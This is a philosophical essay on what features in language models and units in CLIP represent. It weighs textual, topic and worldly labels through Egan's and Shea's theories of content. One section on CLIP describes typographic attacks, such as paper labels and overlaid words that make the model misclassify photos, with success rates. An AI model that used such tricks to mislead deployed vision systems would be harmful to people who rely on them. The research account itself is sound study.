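In Llama 3.1, features tied to input tokens were concentrated in the early layers and almost disappeared after the first third of the model. Features tied to output tokens were rare at the start but made up more than half of the features in the last layer. To confirm the link, Liu and Deng switched features off. In 88 to 100 percent of comparisons, depending on the layer, switching off a feature changed the score of its top token more than switching off a matched feature without a coherent group did.

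The textual reading describes a sizeable minority of features well, especially near the model's input and output. Many others don't correspond to any group of tokens. Some of these control attention, the mechanism by which the model moves information between positions in the text. They eventually affect the output, but which words they make more likely depends on what else is in the text.

We also can't use labels drawn from a feature's output to determine whether it represents only text, because the method returns tokens whatever the feature represents. If a feature represented the real bridge, we would still expect it to promote words like "bridge" and "San Francisco". Definitions that combine what activates a feature with what the feature affects don't settle the question either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature of a concept as a structure whose activation predicts,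 and is causally relevant to, the concept's "presence or expression". In a language model, that could mean its presence in the input text and its expression in the output.

### One string, many strings or a topic

A textual label that names a single string, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", is too narrow, because the bridge feature also fires on text in other languages. Similarly, one of Liu and Deng's features promotes words for "your" in several languages, including Thai and Korean. But a defender of textual labels can say that the feature represents an open class of strings, which has no complete list but does have a rule for deciding whether a new string belongs. Synonyms and translations would then be members of the class.

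Othello, a board game, shows how varied such a class can be. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models represent the world. One of their main examples is a small model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of Othello moves. A simple classifier could tell from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. Editing the activations to change a square also changed the moves that the model predicted. Yet the moves so far determine the position, so "this square is black" can be restated as a fact about the list of moves. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves compare the rules of Othello to a language in which some moves are grammatical and others are not. But many different lists leave the same square black, and they needn't look alike.

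The rule for this version is hard to state. "Strings that activate the feature" fails because it would again make it impossible for the feature to be wrong. "Strings that people use to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge" allows for error, but it brings the bridge back into the description. Mentioning the bridge doesn't necessarily concede that the feature represents it. We have to mention Napoleon to explain a library's subject code for books about him, but the code classifies books and doesn't indicate that Napoleon is present. If the feature works like a subject code, its content is that the input is about the bridge, which is the topic label. The feature might also work without any separate representation of the bridge, much as a clerk can learn to sort chemistry papers from physics papers without understanding either subject.

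A stricter defender could try to leave the bridge out of the label. The feature might represent that the text so far is of a kind that people tend to continue with words like "fog", "cables" and "San Francisco". It would then be in error if it fired on text that people would continue differently. This is a genuine correctness condition that refers only to text and what people write. Translations make it harder to state, because a Japanese passage about the bridge continues with different tokens. The defender has to explain what makes the two continuations the same kind without saying that their words refer to the same things. Perhaps the words occupy similar positions in the statistics of the two languages. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, calls a state that captures such patterns a statistical encoding, and argues that making it more complex doesn't turn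 it into a state whose use depends on what it is about.

The topic label is easier to state and covers the same cases, so it seems better for the bridge feature. The stricter version suits features like the one for digits in base64, where the pattern is in the text itself.

### The parallel with the retina

The argument from the token bottleneck has a close parallel in vision. Everything we see reaches the brain through the retina, so we could restate any fact about the causes of a visual state as a fact about the retinal patterns that produce it. Yet few people would say that we see retinal images. The argument from prediction has a parallel too. A toad's visual state affects its behaviour only through nerves and muscles, so we could restate what the state does as a fact about muscle contractions. But hardly anyone thinks that a toad looking at a worm is representing its own tongue muscles.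 If the possibility of such restatements showed that internal states represent their nearby causes or effects rather than more distant ones, it would show this for every animal with a nervous system.

People can also be connected to something only through text. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) gives the example of Aristotle. Our only causal links to him run through historical texts and testimony, but we can still think about him and not merely about the texts.

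A defender of textual labels therefore has to add a premise that distinguishes tokens from retinal images. One candidate is that words often occur when the things they name are absent. That is a good reason to deny that the feature represents *the bridge is here*, but a weaker reason to deny that it works like a name, because we can also think about Aristotle when he is absent.

The defender could instead say that people who read about Aristotle have met other human beings, while a text-only model has nothing comparable to draw on. That is true, but it undermines the parallel only if content about the world requires some contact with the world other than through text. That requirement is close to what the argument was supposed to establish, and a model that accepts photographs may meet it anyway.

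A more promising premise is that in pre-training, the right token counts as a full success whether or not the sentence is true. By contrast, Williams explains that frogs kept the habit of snapping at small dark moving things because those things were usually flies or other food. The right retinal pattern without the food would have done a frog no good. Neander's point was that toads respond to retinal patterns as a means of responding to worms. A language model seems to do the reverse, keeping track of the bridge, if at all, as a means of predicting text.

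This difference is real, but it doesn't completely block the parallel by itself, because we often represent things only as a means to something else. A bookmaker may care only about money and still keep notes about horses. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly ask whether models come to represent the world as a means to their training objective. The defender also has to show that the feature improves prediction by capturing patterns of usage, and that the bridge itself adds nothing to the explanation of why the feature helps.

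In the Warsaw example, usage differs from fact, and pre-training follows usage. But such cases are unusual. People usually write "Warsaw" because Warsaw is the capital, so the fact helps explain why the prediction succeeds. Developers also commonly train chat models further on people's ratings of their answers, which Williams treats as selection for what the answers mean. The premise about success is therefore weaker for those models than for models that have only been pre-trained.

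## The argument that the theorist chooses the label

The philosopher Frances Egan argues in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* that an internal state and its causes and effects are real, but that these facts are compatible with several contents. Theorists choose between those contents to suit what they want to explain. Her view conflicts with an assumption shared by defenders of worldly labels and defenders of textual ones, that there is an answer to find about what the bridge feature represents. Egan developed the view for brains and defended it at greater length in a 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*.

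### Real vehicles, with content as a gloss

Egan gives the example of a machine that adds. When it is in physical states p₁ and p₂, it goes into a third state, p₃. Two mappings let us describe this as addition. The first sorts the machine's physical states into the types that matter for its operation, called vehicles. The second assigns a number to each vehicle. If the first two vehicles stand for 2 and 3, the third has to stand for 5.

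Egan thinks the vehicles that the first mapping picks out are as real as genes. Biologists group chemical structures into genes by their power to produce proteins, leaving out much of the chemistry. The second mapping can assign two kinds of content. Mathematical content, such as the numbers in the adder, specifies what the system computes. Cognitive content, such as *edge* or *cat*, is not part of the scientific theory. Egan calls it a gloss, meaning an informal characterisation (*Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*). For Claude 3 Sonnet, the theory would include the bridge feature's direction and how active the feature is on a given token, while the name "Golden Gate Bridge" would be part of the gloss.

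The theory also has what Egan calls an ecological component, which covers the conditions in a system's normal surroundings that reliably correlate with its internal states. These facts help explain why the system's computations lead to success. They also constrain the gloss but don't determine it, because several conditions usually correlate with the same state.

The distality problem is a case of this. A cat in the room and a cat-shaped pattern on the retina both correlate with the same brain state, and Egan thinks nobody has said which is the content without relying on facts that already involve meaning. Vision scientists still routinely assign contents. According to Egan, they usually name the cat because they want to explain how an animal succeeds in its surroundings, which is easier to do by talking about cats than about retinal patterns. This reason for choosing the distant cause comes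 from the questions people tend to ask about animals. Someone who only wants to predict what a language model will write next doesn't have the same reason to name the bridge.

A frog's tongue-snapping shows how a theorist's choice of label can depend on the question. The state that triggers it correlates with flies, frog food and small dark moving things. In Egan's version, a theorist might choose *fly* to explain the frog's place in its environment, *food* to explain its survival, and *small dark moving thing* to explain how the prey-catching mechanism works. The theorist could also choose *undetached fly part* over *fly*, because such a part would feed the frog just as well as a whole fly. Egan thinks we ignore this option because our language divides the world into flies and not into fly parts.

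Error is still possible on this account. Once a theorist chooses the label *fly*, the state misrepresents whenever it occurs without a fly. But it is a mistake only relative to that label, and another theorist's label could make the same occurrence correct.

Egan also notes that *fly* emphasises what normally produces the state, while *frog food* emphasises what the state leads to. Similarly, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that input-based and output-based descriptions of network features were good at predicting different things. This fits Egan's view well, since each description serves a different purpose. But it doesn't strongly favour her view, because two descriptions can also be partial accounts of one content.

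### Shea's realist alternative

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2018) agrees that vehicles are real but argues that causal facts determine their content too. He starts with task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces across a range of inputs and conditions, and that some process has stabilised. The process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's own contribution to keeping an organism alive. Deliberate design can take the place of such a process. To achieve these outcomes, a system needs internal states whose relations to the world it can exploit. For instance, the firing of a cell R in a frog might correlate with a fly at a particular place.

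R correlates with many other things, so Shea needs a way to choose what it represents. Shea chooses the correlations that explain how the system achieves its task functions without help from a further correlation. R's correlation with little black things helps explain how frogs get fed only if we add that little black things near frogs tend to be nutritious insects, whereas its correlation with the insects explains this without the addition. Shea calls the information this second correlation carries unmediated explanatory information, and holds that R represents whatever that information is about. This criterion also excludes the pattern on the retina, even if R correlates with it more tightly.

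Shea applies the method to ALCOVE, a small neural network that sorts objects into categories using features such as brightness and size. Suppose it has learned to put objects into one of two boxes. Units in its middle layer come to respond to particular objects. Such a unit correlates most strongly with activity in the input units, less strongly with the visible features of its object, less still with the object itself, and least with the object's category and the correct box. Shea still concludes that the unit represents the object, because the best explanation of how the network sorts correctly is that the input units register features, the middle units identify the object, and the output units give its category. So his theory avoids the bias towards near causes that Artiga and Sebastián found in theories based on the strength of a correlation.

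But Shea gave the network in this example a goal in the world outside it, which is to put objects into boxes. A language model in pre-training only has to predict tokens, so the same method might give its features contents that concern text. Shea's theory allows this for individual features. It requires a system to have some task functions and some representations that concern things outside it, but the system's other states can represent its sensory inputs or its own internal condition. Realism about content therefore doesn't by itself support labels that refer to things in the world.

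Shea also offers a rough test for finding the right correlation. We imagine strengthening one candidate, for example from 95 to 100 percent, while everything else stays the same. The candidate that matters is probably the one whose strengthening most improves the system's performance and whose weakening most harms it. For the bridge feature, the result could depend on whether good performance means predicting text or giving accurate directions, so we can't apply the test until we know the model's task functions.

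The argument for distant contents also rests on what Shea calls bridging. When someone fires a rifle, a finger moves the trigger and the trigger releases the firing pin. Saying that the pin represents the finger's movement would only relabel one step in a chain that we can already describe. By contrast, when a monkey chooses the larger of two collections of objects, many different images and sounds can lead to the same internal state, and many different arm movements can complete the choice. If we only trace how each stimulus leads to each movement, we get a long list of separate sequences. The number of objects in each collection, which is a fact about the monkey's surroundings, unites these sequences. Shea concludes that an explanation limited to nearby causes and effects would miss a real pattern.

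The bridge feature seems to show the same kind of pattern, since photographs and sentences in several languages all activate it. A label that listed strings and arrays of pixels would miss what these inputs have in common, but the topic label *the input is about the Golden Gate Bridge* groups them together. This pattern is therefore a good argument against labelling the feature with a list of stimuli, and a much weaker one against the topic label.

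Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, accepts that a full explanation has to mention distant patterns but denies that it has to mention content. It can cite a correlation between a condition in the world and one internal state, and another between a second internal state and an outcome. Adding that the first state represents the condition is convenient but explains nothing further. Shea had already considered this objection in the book, and replied that anyone who accepts the relevant cluster of correlations, functions and internal processes has accepted everything the theory needs, so any remaining dispute would be over the word "representation". Egan denies that the dispute is merely verbal, because if the cluster explains success and failure by itself, content adds nothing to the explanation. Heemskerk, in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, has since defended an explanatory role for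 content against Egan, using a case study from neuroscience.

### Causal facts or clearer explanations

Egan's main objection is that Shea's theory depends on the theorist's interests without acknowledging it. It is true of the frog that a fly causes R to fire, that a small dark moving thing does, and that a nutritious flying object does, and all three claims describe objective relations. Egan says that Shea's preferred explanation looks more direct only because Shea has already described the frog's task as getting nutrients. Given that description, an explanation that mentions nutritious objects is more transparent because it needs one fewer fact. But theorists are the ones who prefer transparent explanations, and a naturalistic theory can't use their preference to determine what a frog's cells represent.

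Shea, in a reply also titled *Representation in Cognitive Science*, answers with the example of a rat that sets off from a location L in a maze, finds food, and learns to repeat the route. One of its brain cells fires at L, and the firing also correlates with a black dot on the floor there and with a certain arrangement of visible landmarks. The route led to food because the rat was at L, so the location, unlike the dot, helped to cause the learning. Similarly, a fly's blackness doesn't cause the frog to survive. Shea accepts that explanations that cite the real causes may also be easier to follow, but thinks this is a side effect.

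Egan and Shea disagree partly because they are asking about different effects. Egan's three claims concern what makes R fire, and a small dark moving thing is a good answer to that, since a suitable pellet would also make it fire. Shea's reply concerns what made the frog's behaviour persist, and a pellet is a poor answer to that because it has no food value. Once we ask about persistence, Shea's choice seems to rest on causal facts. Egan can still ask why content should depend on what made the behaviour persist rather than on how the mechanism works now. Shea concedes that our interests may affect whether we look for such explanations, but insists that the property they pick out exists whether or not anyone looks for it. One reason to single out that property is that it separates successes from other outcomes, which Shea says correlations alone cannot do.

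I think this reply defends Shea against the charge of covertly relying on a preference for clarity. It doesn't show that every useful content label has to answer the question about persistence. Shea also leaves some indeterminacy, since the theory gives no basis for choosing between *fly* and *flying nutritious object*.

In *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (*BJPS Review of Books*), Orlandi (2026) argues that our inability to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that the answer depends entirely on what we want to know. Which contents are plausible depends on how the mechanism works and on the system and environment it works in. Egan agrees that these facts rule out many contents. The disagreement is over the few that remain, and a realist can say that the content is a little vague.

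Orlandi also objects to Egan's claim that content isn't essential to a state because the same kind of state could have had a different content in another system. For example, the visual and auditory systems might perform the same mathematical operation. Orlandi replies that whether their states would then be of the same kind is an open question, and that it is circular to assume they would be. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and in what context. This example seems to me to support Egan's view at least as much as Orlandi's, because people decide what to use the barometer for. A state's use supports realism only if the system that contains the state determines that use.

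Orlandi also asks why an assigned content should pick out the right causes of behaviour if nothing about the state itself makes the content correct. Egan's book compares contents to numbers on a temperature scale. 212 in Fahrenheit and 100 in Celsius pick out the same temperature, and different contents can likewise pick out the same underlying state. *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation*, published in 2025, argues that the cases differ because the two figures name one property, the boiling point of water, whereas the contents in Egan's example concern two chemically different substances. The labels for the bridge feature raise a similar difficulty. No formula converts "bridge" to "text about the bridge" the way one converts Fahrenheit to Celsius, and different firings count as errors under the two labels. Egan can correctly reply that all the labels still pick out the same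 feature, but the choice between them matters more than the choice of a temperature scale.

A different complaint is that Egan gives science too much authority over meaning. In the book, Egan says that science can explain how a subject's activity is directed at parts of the world, and that a gloss then turns this directedness into determinate content. Chirimuuta, in *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, objects that scientific explanations are assumed from the start to deal only in causes, so the absence of meaning from them does not show that meaning is less real. In *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan denies that we have to choose between science and our everyday ways of describing minds. Chirimuuta's point supports ordinary talk of people's beliefs more than it supports a worldly label for a network feature, because the label is not part of a long-established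 practice of giving and asking for reasons.

### Finding a vehicle without its label

Egan's view needs a clear line between vehicles, which are real, and contents, which theorists assign. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies argue that neuroscientists can't draw the line this way. To find a vehicle, neuroscientists look for neural activity that correlates with what they already take to be its content, such as a cue or an aspect of behaviour. They then revise both together. They might decide that the timing of a cell's firing matters rather than its rate, or that the vehicle is a whole population of cells. If assigning content is so important for finding vehicles, Mace and Roskies see no good reason to leave it out of the theory. They suspect that Egan will have to become either a pragmatist about vehicles too or a realist about both. Neander, as we saw, also expected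 content pragmatism to turn into some other position.

In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that the cue or stimulus is an experimental variable and not a content. Its relation to the neural activity is usually causal, and describing that relation is part of the theory. The pragmatist and the realist disagree about whether such relations fix content independently of the theorist's goals. A provisional label can also guide the search for a vehicle without being essential to the vehicle found. For example, a scientist might call some cells edge detectors, investigate exactly what they respond to, and then change the label.

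For network features, the strength of the criticism depends on how researchers found the feature. It is weakest for single units in CLIP, since the network's design determines what the units are before anyone names them. It is also fairly weak for one feature in a finished sparse autoencoder, since researchers label features after training. The bridge feature, for example, had a direction before it had a name. Researchers may have picked it from millions because its label was striking, but that affects which vehicle they discuss, not what the vehicle is. *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* asks what makes two vehicles the same if their content doesn't. The answer is simpler for networks than for human minds, because we can specify a vehicle in a network by its layer and direction.

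The criticism is stronger when we ask why researchers should use one dictionary of features rather than another. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) states the difficulty in its title. For example, Wang and colleagues' token-level and chunk-level autoencoders found quite different features in the same layer of one model. If researchers prefer a dictionary because more of its features are easy to label, their judgements about content affect which vehicles they end up with.

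The argument is strongest for classifiers trained on labelled examples, like the one that recovered the colour of Othello squares. The labels determine which direction the classifier finds, so different labels could have produced a different direction. Egan could still say that the colour of a square is an experimental variable. The classifier's training would not settle whether "black" describes the board or the list of moves, which is a question about content.

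In all of these cases, a direction is also a real vehicle, for Egan, only if it plays a causal role in the capacity that the theory explains. An autoencoder could describe a model's activations using directions that the model doesn't use. Clamping can show that changing a direction has effects, but showing that the model ordinarily uses that direction takes more work. For network features, realism about vehicles may therefore need as much defence as pragmatism about content.

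### Three purposes and three labels

Suppose a traveller in San Francisco asks Claude how to cycle to Sausalito, across the strait. The bridge feature fires, Claude recommends riding over the bridge, and the traveller gets there. Three researchers have the same records of what makes the feature fire and how clamping it changes the model's output.

| Purpose | Label | When the feature is in error |
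|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's next words | Words about the bridge are coming | It fires but no such words follow |
| Find conversations on a subject | The input is about the bridge | It fires on input about something else |
| Explain how the advice helped | The Golden Gate Bridge | The model applies it to some other structure |

The first researcher wants to predict output and doesn't need to know whether the bridge exists. The second is counting how often people discuss the bridge. A conversation counts even if Claude never names the bridge, so the first label would be wrong for this purpose. The third wants to explain why the traveller reached Sausalito. The word "bridge" in Claude's reply doesn't fully explain that, because the traveller also needed a real bridge that led there.

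Whether a firing counts as correct can depend on the label. Another traveller uploads an uncaptioned photograph of a replica in a park and asks how to get there, and Claude gives directions to San Francisco. The first researcher counts the firing as correct, because words about the bridge followed. The second may be unsure, because it is unclear whether a topic label covers a replica. The third counts the firing as a mistake, which helps to explain why the traveller went to the wrong place.

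On Egan's view, none of the researchers has to be wrong about what the feature represents. However, a realist might also accept more than one label. Shea allows a single vehicle to serve different purposes if different parts of a system use different correlations it carries. A firefly's flash means roughly that a receptive female is nearby, but it also carries the information that a small, nutritious insect is there. If one part of Claude used the bridge feature to choose words and another used it to retrieve facts about routes, the feature could have two contents regardless of anyone's purposes.

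To test the two views against each other, researchers could trace which later parts of the model use the feature, and for what. If different labels matched different uses, a realist could explain why there are several. If the model used the feature in only one way and the labels still varied with the researchers' questions, Egan's explanation would look better. A realist could still respond that only one label gives the content and that the others are useful descriptions of the feature's causes or effects.

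### Limits on the choice of label

On Egan's view, a label isn't justified just because somebody finds it useful. Her example is interpreting a system's states as representing the Dow Jones index of share prices. However much a trader might want such a system, the interpretation is justified only if the states track the market's movements. Short of a miracle, that requires a causal connection between the states and the prices.

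Similarly, the view rules out the label *the bridge is open today*, even though a traveller might want the feature to represent that. Claude's weights are fixed after training, so a closure this morning affects the feature only if it affects the input, for example because someone mentions it. The view also gives little support to *the bridge is here* as a label for the feature's response to ordinary text, because people write about the bridge from anywhere.

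The third researcher's label needs a different connection to the bridge, and the training text may provide one. People wrote that the bridge leads north from San Francisco because it does. If it had led somewhere else, they would have written something different, and the trained model would probably have associated the feature with different directions. This dependence on the bridge is real, but it concerns what the model associates with the feature, not when the feature fires. Egan's scientific examples mostly involve states that track changing conditions, such as the position of a nearby object or the angle of a joint, so it is unclear whether this looser kind of tracking is enough to justify a distal gloss. If it isn't, the third researcher can still cite the bridge in explaining the journey, but can't use it as the feature's label.

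A label also has to fit the way the system uses the vehicle, since Egan requires the theorist to explain how the system uses that state in exercising the capacity being explained. Suppose the feature fired whenever anyone mentioned the bridge, but Claude's directions depended on some other part of the model. The topic label might still help to find conversations, but "the Golden Gate Bridge" would be a poor label for explaining the directions.

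The most direct objection to the deflationary view would be a realist theory that chooses between the remaining candidates using only causal facts and explains why those facts matter whatever the theorist's purpose. Shea's theory is a serious attempt to do this, but applying it to Claude requires an account of which outcomes training stabilised. Egan's view would also face an objection if researchers could not identify vehicles without already settling what they represent. The autoencoder results make this dependence look unlikely for individual features, but harder to dismiss for the choice of a dictionary.

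Egan wants the account to fit the way scientists actually assign content, so scientific practice is also evidence for or against it. The philosopher William Bechtel argued that the account doesn't fit. He thought neuroscientists studying place cells, which fire when a rat is in a particular location, were trying to discover what the cells represent. Egan replied that the neuroscientists were trying to discover what the cells respond to and how they affect behaviour, and that talk of representation was a convenient way to report the results. The tests researchers have applied to feature labels fit Egan's reading quite well, since they mostly check whether a label predicts a feature's firing or its effects. Egan's view would be harder to defend if two labels made all the same predictions and researchers still had good evidence, independent of their purposes, that one of them was wrong.

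## What the CLIP neurons show

CLIP's neurons are the best-known case of cross-modal invariance in an artificial network. CLIP's mistakes also make it useful for testing labels for what its neurons represent, since rival labels differ mainly over which responses are errors. Researchers have found very simple ways to cause mistakes, such as sticking a paper note on an apple.

### How captions train the image encoder

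*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI built CLIP. The researchers collected 400 million pictures from the internet, each with accompanying text, and trained two networks together. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. The researchers first trained a network to predict each caption word for word, but it learned slowly because people write such varied things next to pictures. They then switched to the easier task of matching each picture in a batch to its caption.

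For picture i and caption j, the network computes a score

sᵢⱼ = k · cos(uᵢ, vⱼ)

where u and v are the two lists of numbers and k is a positive scale that the network also learns. The cosine is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. With N pairs in the batch, the loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ]

The first fraction is the probability that the network gives to picture i's own caption out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability it gives to caption i's own picture out of all the pictures. Training lowers the loss by pulling matched pairs together and pushing mismatched ones apart. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, but three are enough to show how it works. Suppose the scores are these:

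| Picture | "The Golden Gate Bridge at dusk" | "A Spider-Man comic" | "A green apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the bridge | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cover of the comic | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Photograph of the apple | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The network assigns the comic's caption a probability of 58 percent among the captions in the middle row, and assigns the comic a probability of 67 percent among the pictures in the middle column. The loss for the whole batch is about 0.28.

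Suppose the cover has "Spider-Man" printed across the top and the image encoder learns to read it, which raises the middle score from 2 to 4. The two probabilities become 91 and 94 percent, and the loss falls to about 0.15. The loss would fall by the same amount if the encoder raised the score equally by learning to recognise the costume instead. Because the loss depends only on the scores, anything in a picture that helps match it to its caption can lower the loss.

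To classify a new picture, a user writes one caption for each possible answer, such as "an image of an apple", and picks the caption with the highest score.

### Photographs, drawings and pictures of words

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied several versions of CLIP, mainly a mid-sized one called RN50x4. They used two methods to find out what a unit responds to. Feature visualisation adjusts an image's pixels step by step to make the unit fire more strongly. The other method searches a large collection of images for those that make the unit fire most. In a sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer, the researchers judged 76 percent to be interpretable.

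Unit 244, the Spider-Man neuron, fires on photographs of the character in costume, comics and drawings of him, the word "spider", and real spiders. Goh and colleagues contrast it with a person detector in InceptionV1, an older vision network, which responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text.

Unit 244 is in CLIP's image encoder, which never receives text, although summaries of this result often say that the unit responds to both images and text. The word "spider" enters the encoder as a picture of letters, and the layers before the unit have to recognize it. CLIP also has a text encoder, and the two encoders produce similar outputs for a photograph of a spider and the typed word "spider". But Goh and colleagues thought this agreement less interesting, because the training objective directly rewards it and so leads us to expect it. The surprising finding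 is that a single unit in the image encoder responds to such different kinds of picture.

This doesn't by itself rule out Dretske's argument from two routes, since Dretske allowed the routes to be different signs that arrive through one sense. But each input must be a sign of the same thing. Spider-Man is an awkward example because he doesn't exist. A photograph of him shows an actor or a fan in a costume, and the word "spider" is usually about spiders. These inputs share a subject that people draw, film and write about.

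Goh and colleagues came to a similar view. They worried that the term "concept neurons" would lead people to read too much into the units, and preferred to think of each one as something like "the visual version of a topic feature". The unit they studied most closely was for Donald Trump, the only person for whom they found a unit in every version of CLIP. They labelled about 650 pictures on which it fired to different degrees. More than 90 percent of the pictures with the strongest responses were related to Trump, but the unit also fired, more weakly, for associates such as Mike Pence. Similarly, a unit for the colour yellow responds to the written words "banana" and "lemon". A unit that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana" fires hardest on flags and country names, but its moderate responses are more common and seem to depend mostly on the ethnicity of the people shown, which a label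 based only on the strongest responses would miss.

A few units don't fit a topic label well. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common except their first letters. Another responds to angels, to the words "Los Angeles" and to California on a map. Goh and colleagues could not rule out coincidence, but if these links are real, similar spelling can make one unit respond to unrelated subjects, even in one of the last layers. The response to the map also suggests that a link that began with spelling can extend to pictures that don't contain the text.

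Automatic labelling methods also disagree about such units. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) compared labels for 512 units in a smaller version of CLIP. An earlier method, MILAN, had labelled 168 of them "text". The paper's newer method often found that these units each responded to a specific word or to text on a particular subject, such as video games.

According to OpenAI's announcement of the discovery, CLIP can often identify a photograph as taken in San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood, but the researchers never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information was in a direction or some more complicated pattern across many units. Most of the people whom CLIP can recognise don't have their own unit either. The famous units are therefore a selection of the cases in which a single unit is easy to name, and we can't assume that CLIP's other ways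 of encoding a place or a person show the same invariance.

### The comparison with the human brain

OpenAI compared unit 244 with a neuron from an earlier experiment on people. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. The neuron in OpenAI's comparison fired when the patient saw photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, or her name in writing. It also fired for photographs of her dressed as Catwoman, but not for other images of Catwoman.

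Responses to names were uncommon. Of 132 units (single neurons or small groups) that responded to anything in the experiment, 51 responded consistently to different pictures of a particular person, building, animal or object, and eight responded to both a person and that person's name. A later study, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, used different criteria and found a higher share. Of 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, 86 also responded to the written name of what it showed.

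Another of the 2005 recordings bears more directly on content. One patient mistook pictures of the Baha'i Temple for pictures of the Sydney Opera House. A small group of neurons in that patient's brain responded to photographs of both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera", but not to "Eiffel Tower". We can reasonably call the response to the temple an error because it matched the patient's misidentification. With CLIP, we can't ask for an identification of the picture to compare with the unit's response. The closest substitute is the caption score, which the units help to compute.

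Human neurons can also have input routes that CLIP lacks, such as smell. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a neuron in the amygdala that responded to a picture of a banana, the smell of banana and the written word. In a laboratory, the smell may not come from a real banana, but elsewhere it usually does, so it is a much better sign of a banana than the word is. This neuron is therefore closer to the rattlesnake example than unit 244 is.

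Even so, the human findings don't settle what in the world such neurons represent, so we can't use them to label CLIP's neurons. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, describe a neuron that responded to pictures of the actor Mr. T and to his written name. It also responded to Dolph Lundgren. Both men played Rocky's opponents in the *Rocky* films, but the neuron did not respond to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. They regard this as an association learned from experience. They also reject a recent proposal that some such responses reflect visual similarity, partly because the study behind it showed each picture only once. If they are right, shared appearance doesn't fully explain these responses, but the neurons still respond to more than one individual.

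### When the label wins

Goh and colleagues tried mislabelling objects because CLIP responds to written words. In the best-known example, they attached a paper label with the word "iPod" to a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with near certainty. They called such tricks typographic attacks. When they printed "iPod" eight times over a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP assigned 95.5 percent to iPod and 0.2 percent to meerkat.

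They tested this by adding words to 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and counting how often the top answer changed to the intended one. The words altered about 7 or 8 percent of the pixels.

| Text added to the photograph | Intended wrong answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
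| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

The dollar signs work by activating a unit that OpenAI calls the finance neuron, which also responds to piggy banks. Making this unit fire was enough to make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank.

Noever and Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, tried many variations, mostly one picture at a time. CLIP classified an apple labelled "bee" as a bee with more than 98 percent confidence. It also answered "bee" when the apple was labelled "beetle", which wasn't among the possible answers. Small lettering had less effect. The word "bike" in small type on a picture of a Model T Ford only lowered CLIP's confidence in its answer, while "mountain bike" in larger type changed the answer. When they wrote the word "alphabet" in letters made of spider webs, CLIP identified the webs but not the word.

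The problem has persisted in newer models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which tests such attacks on household robots, reports that misleading labels in the SCAM benchmark's real photographs lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26 percent. Goh and colleagues also gave CLIP a version of the Stroop test, in which people must name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The mismatch slows people down, whereas CLIP makes many errors. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) studied the same task and found colour units, some in CLIP's earlier layers, that respond to more than one kind of input.

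The units may represent things in the world even though a word so easily takes the place of the thing. A frog snaps at pellets, and philosophers who think the frog represents flies or food call this an error. Someone who thinks the units represent things in the world can likewise count the apple as a case of misrepresentation.

However, the frog gets no food from the pellet, whereas responding to written words helped CLIP during training. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, suggest that CLIP confuses words with objects because products, signs and labels often show a word next to the thing it names. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) attributes CLIP's reading of text to captions that repeat the words visible in the picture. With such pairs, reading works very well for finding the right caption, even if the picture doesn't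 show the thing itself. Because training favoured responses to lettering, they are harder to dismiss as a malfunction.

One of the words that worked was "meow," which people often write when they post pictures of cats, though it neither names a cat nor looks like one. People who post about saving money likewise often write dollar signs. Someone who thinks the units represent things in the world has to treat these responses as further misidentifications, but they are to be expected if the units are about topics or captions.

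### Four inputs and four contents

A hypothetical unit fires on a photograph of an iPod, a drawing of one, a card with "iPod" written on it, and an apple with that card attached. This example is simplified, because the apple tests measured the whole network's answer rather than one unit's response. The table shows which firings would be mistaken under each of four accounts of what the unit represents.

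| Content | Photograph | Drawing | Written word | Labelled apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An iPod is present in the scene | Correct | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| The picture is about iPods | Correct | Correct | Correct | Mistaken |
| A caption for the picture would probably mention an iPod | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
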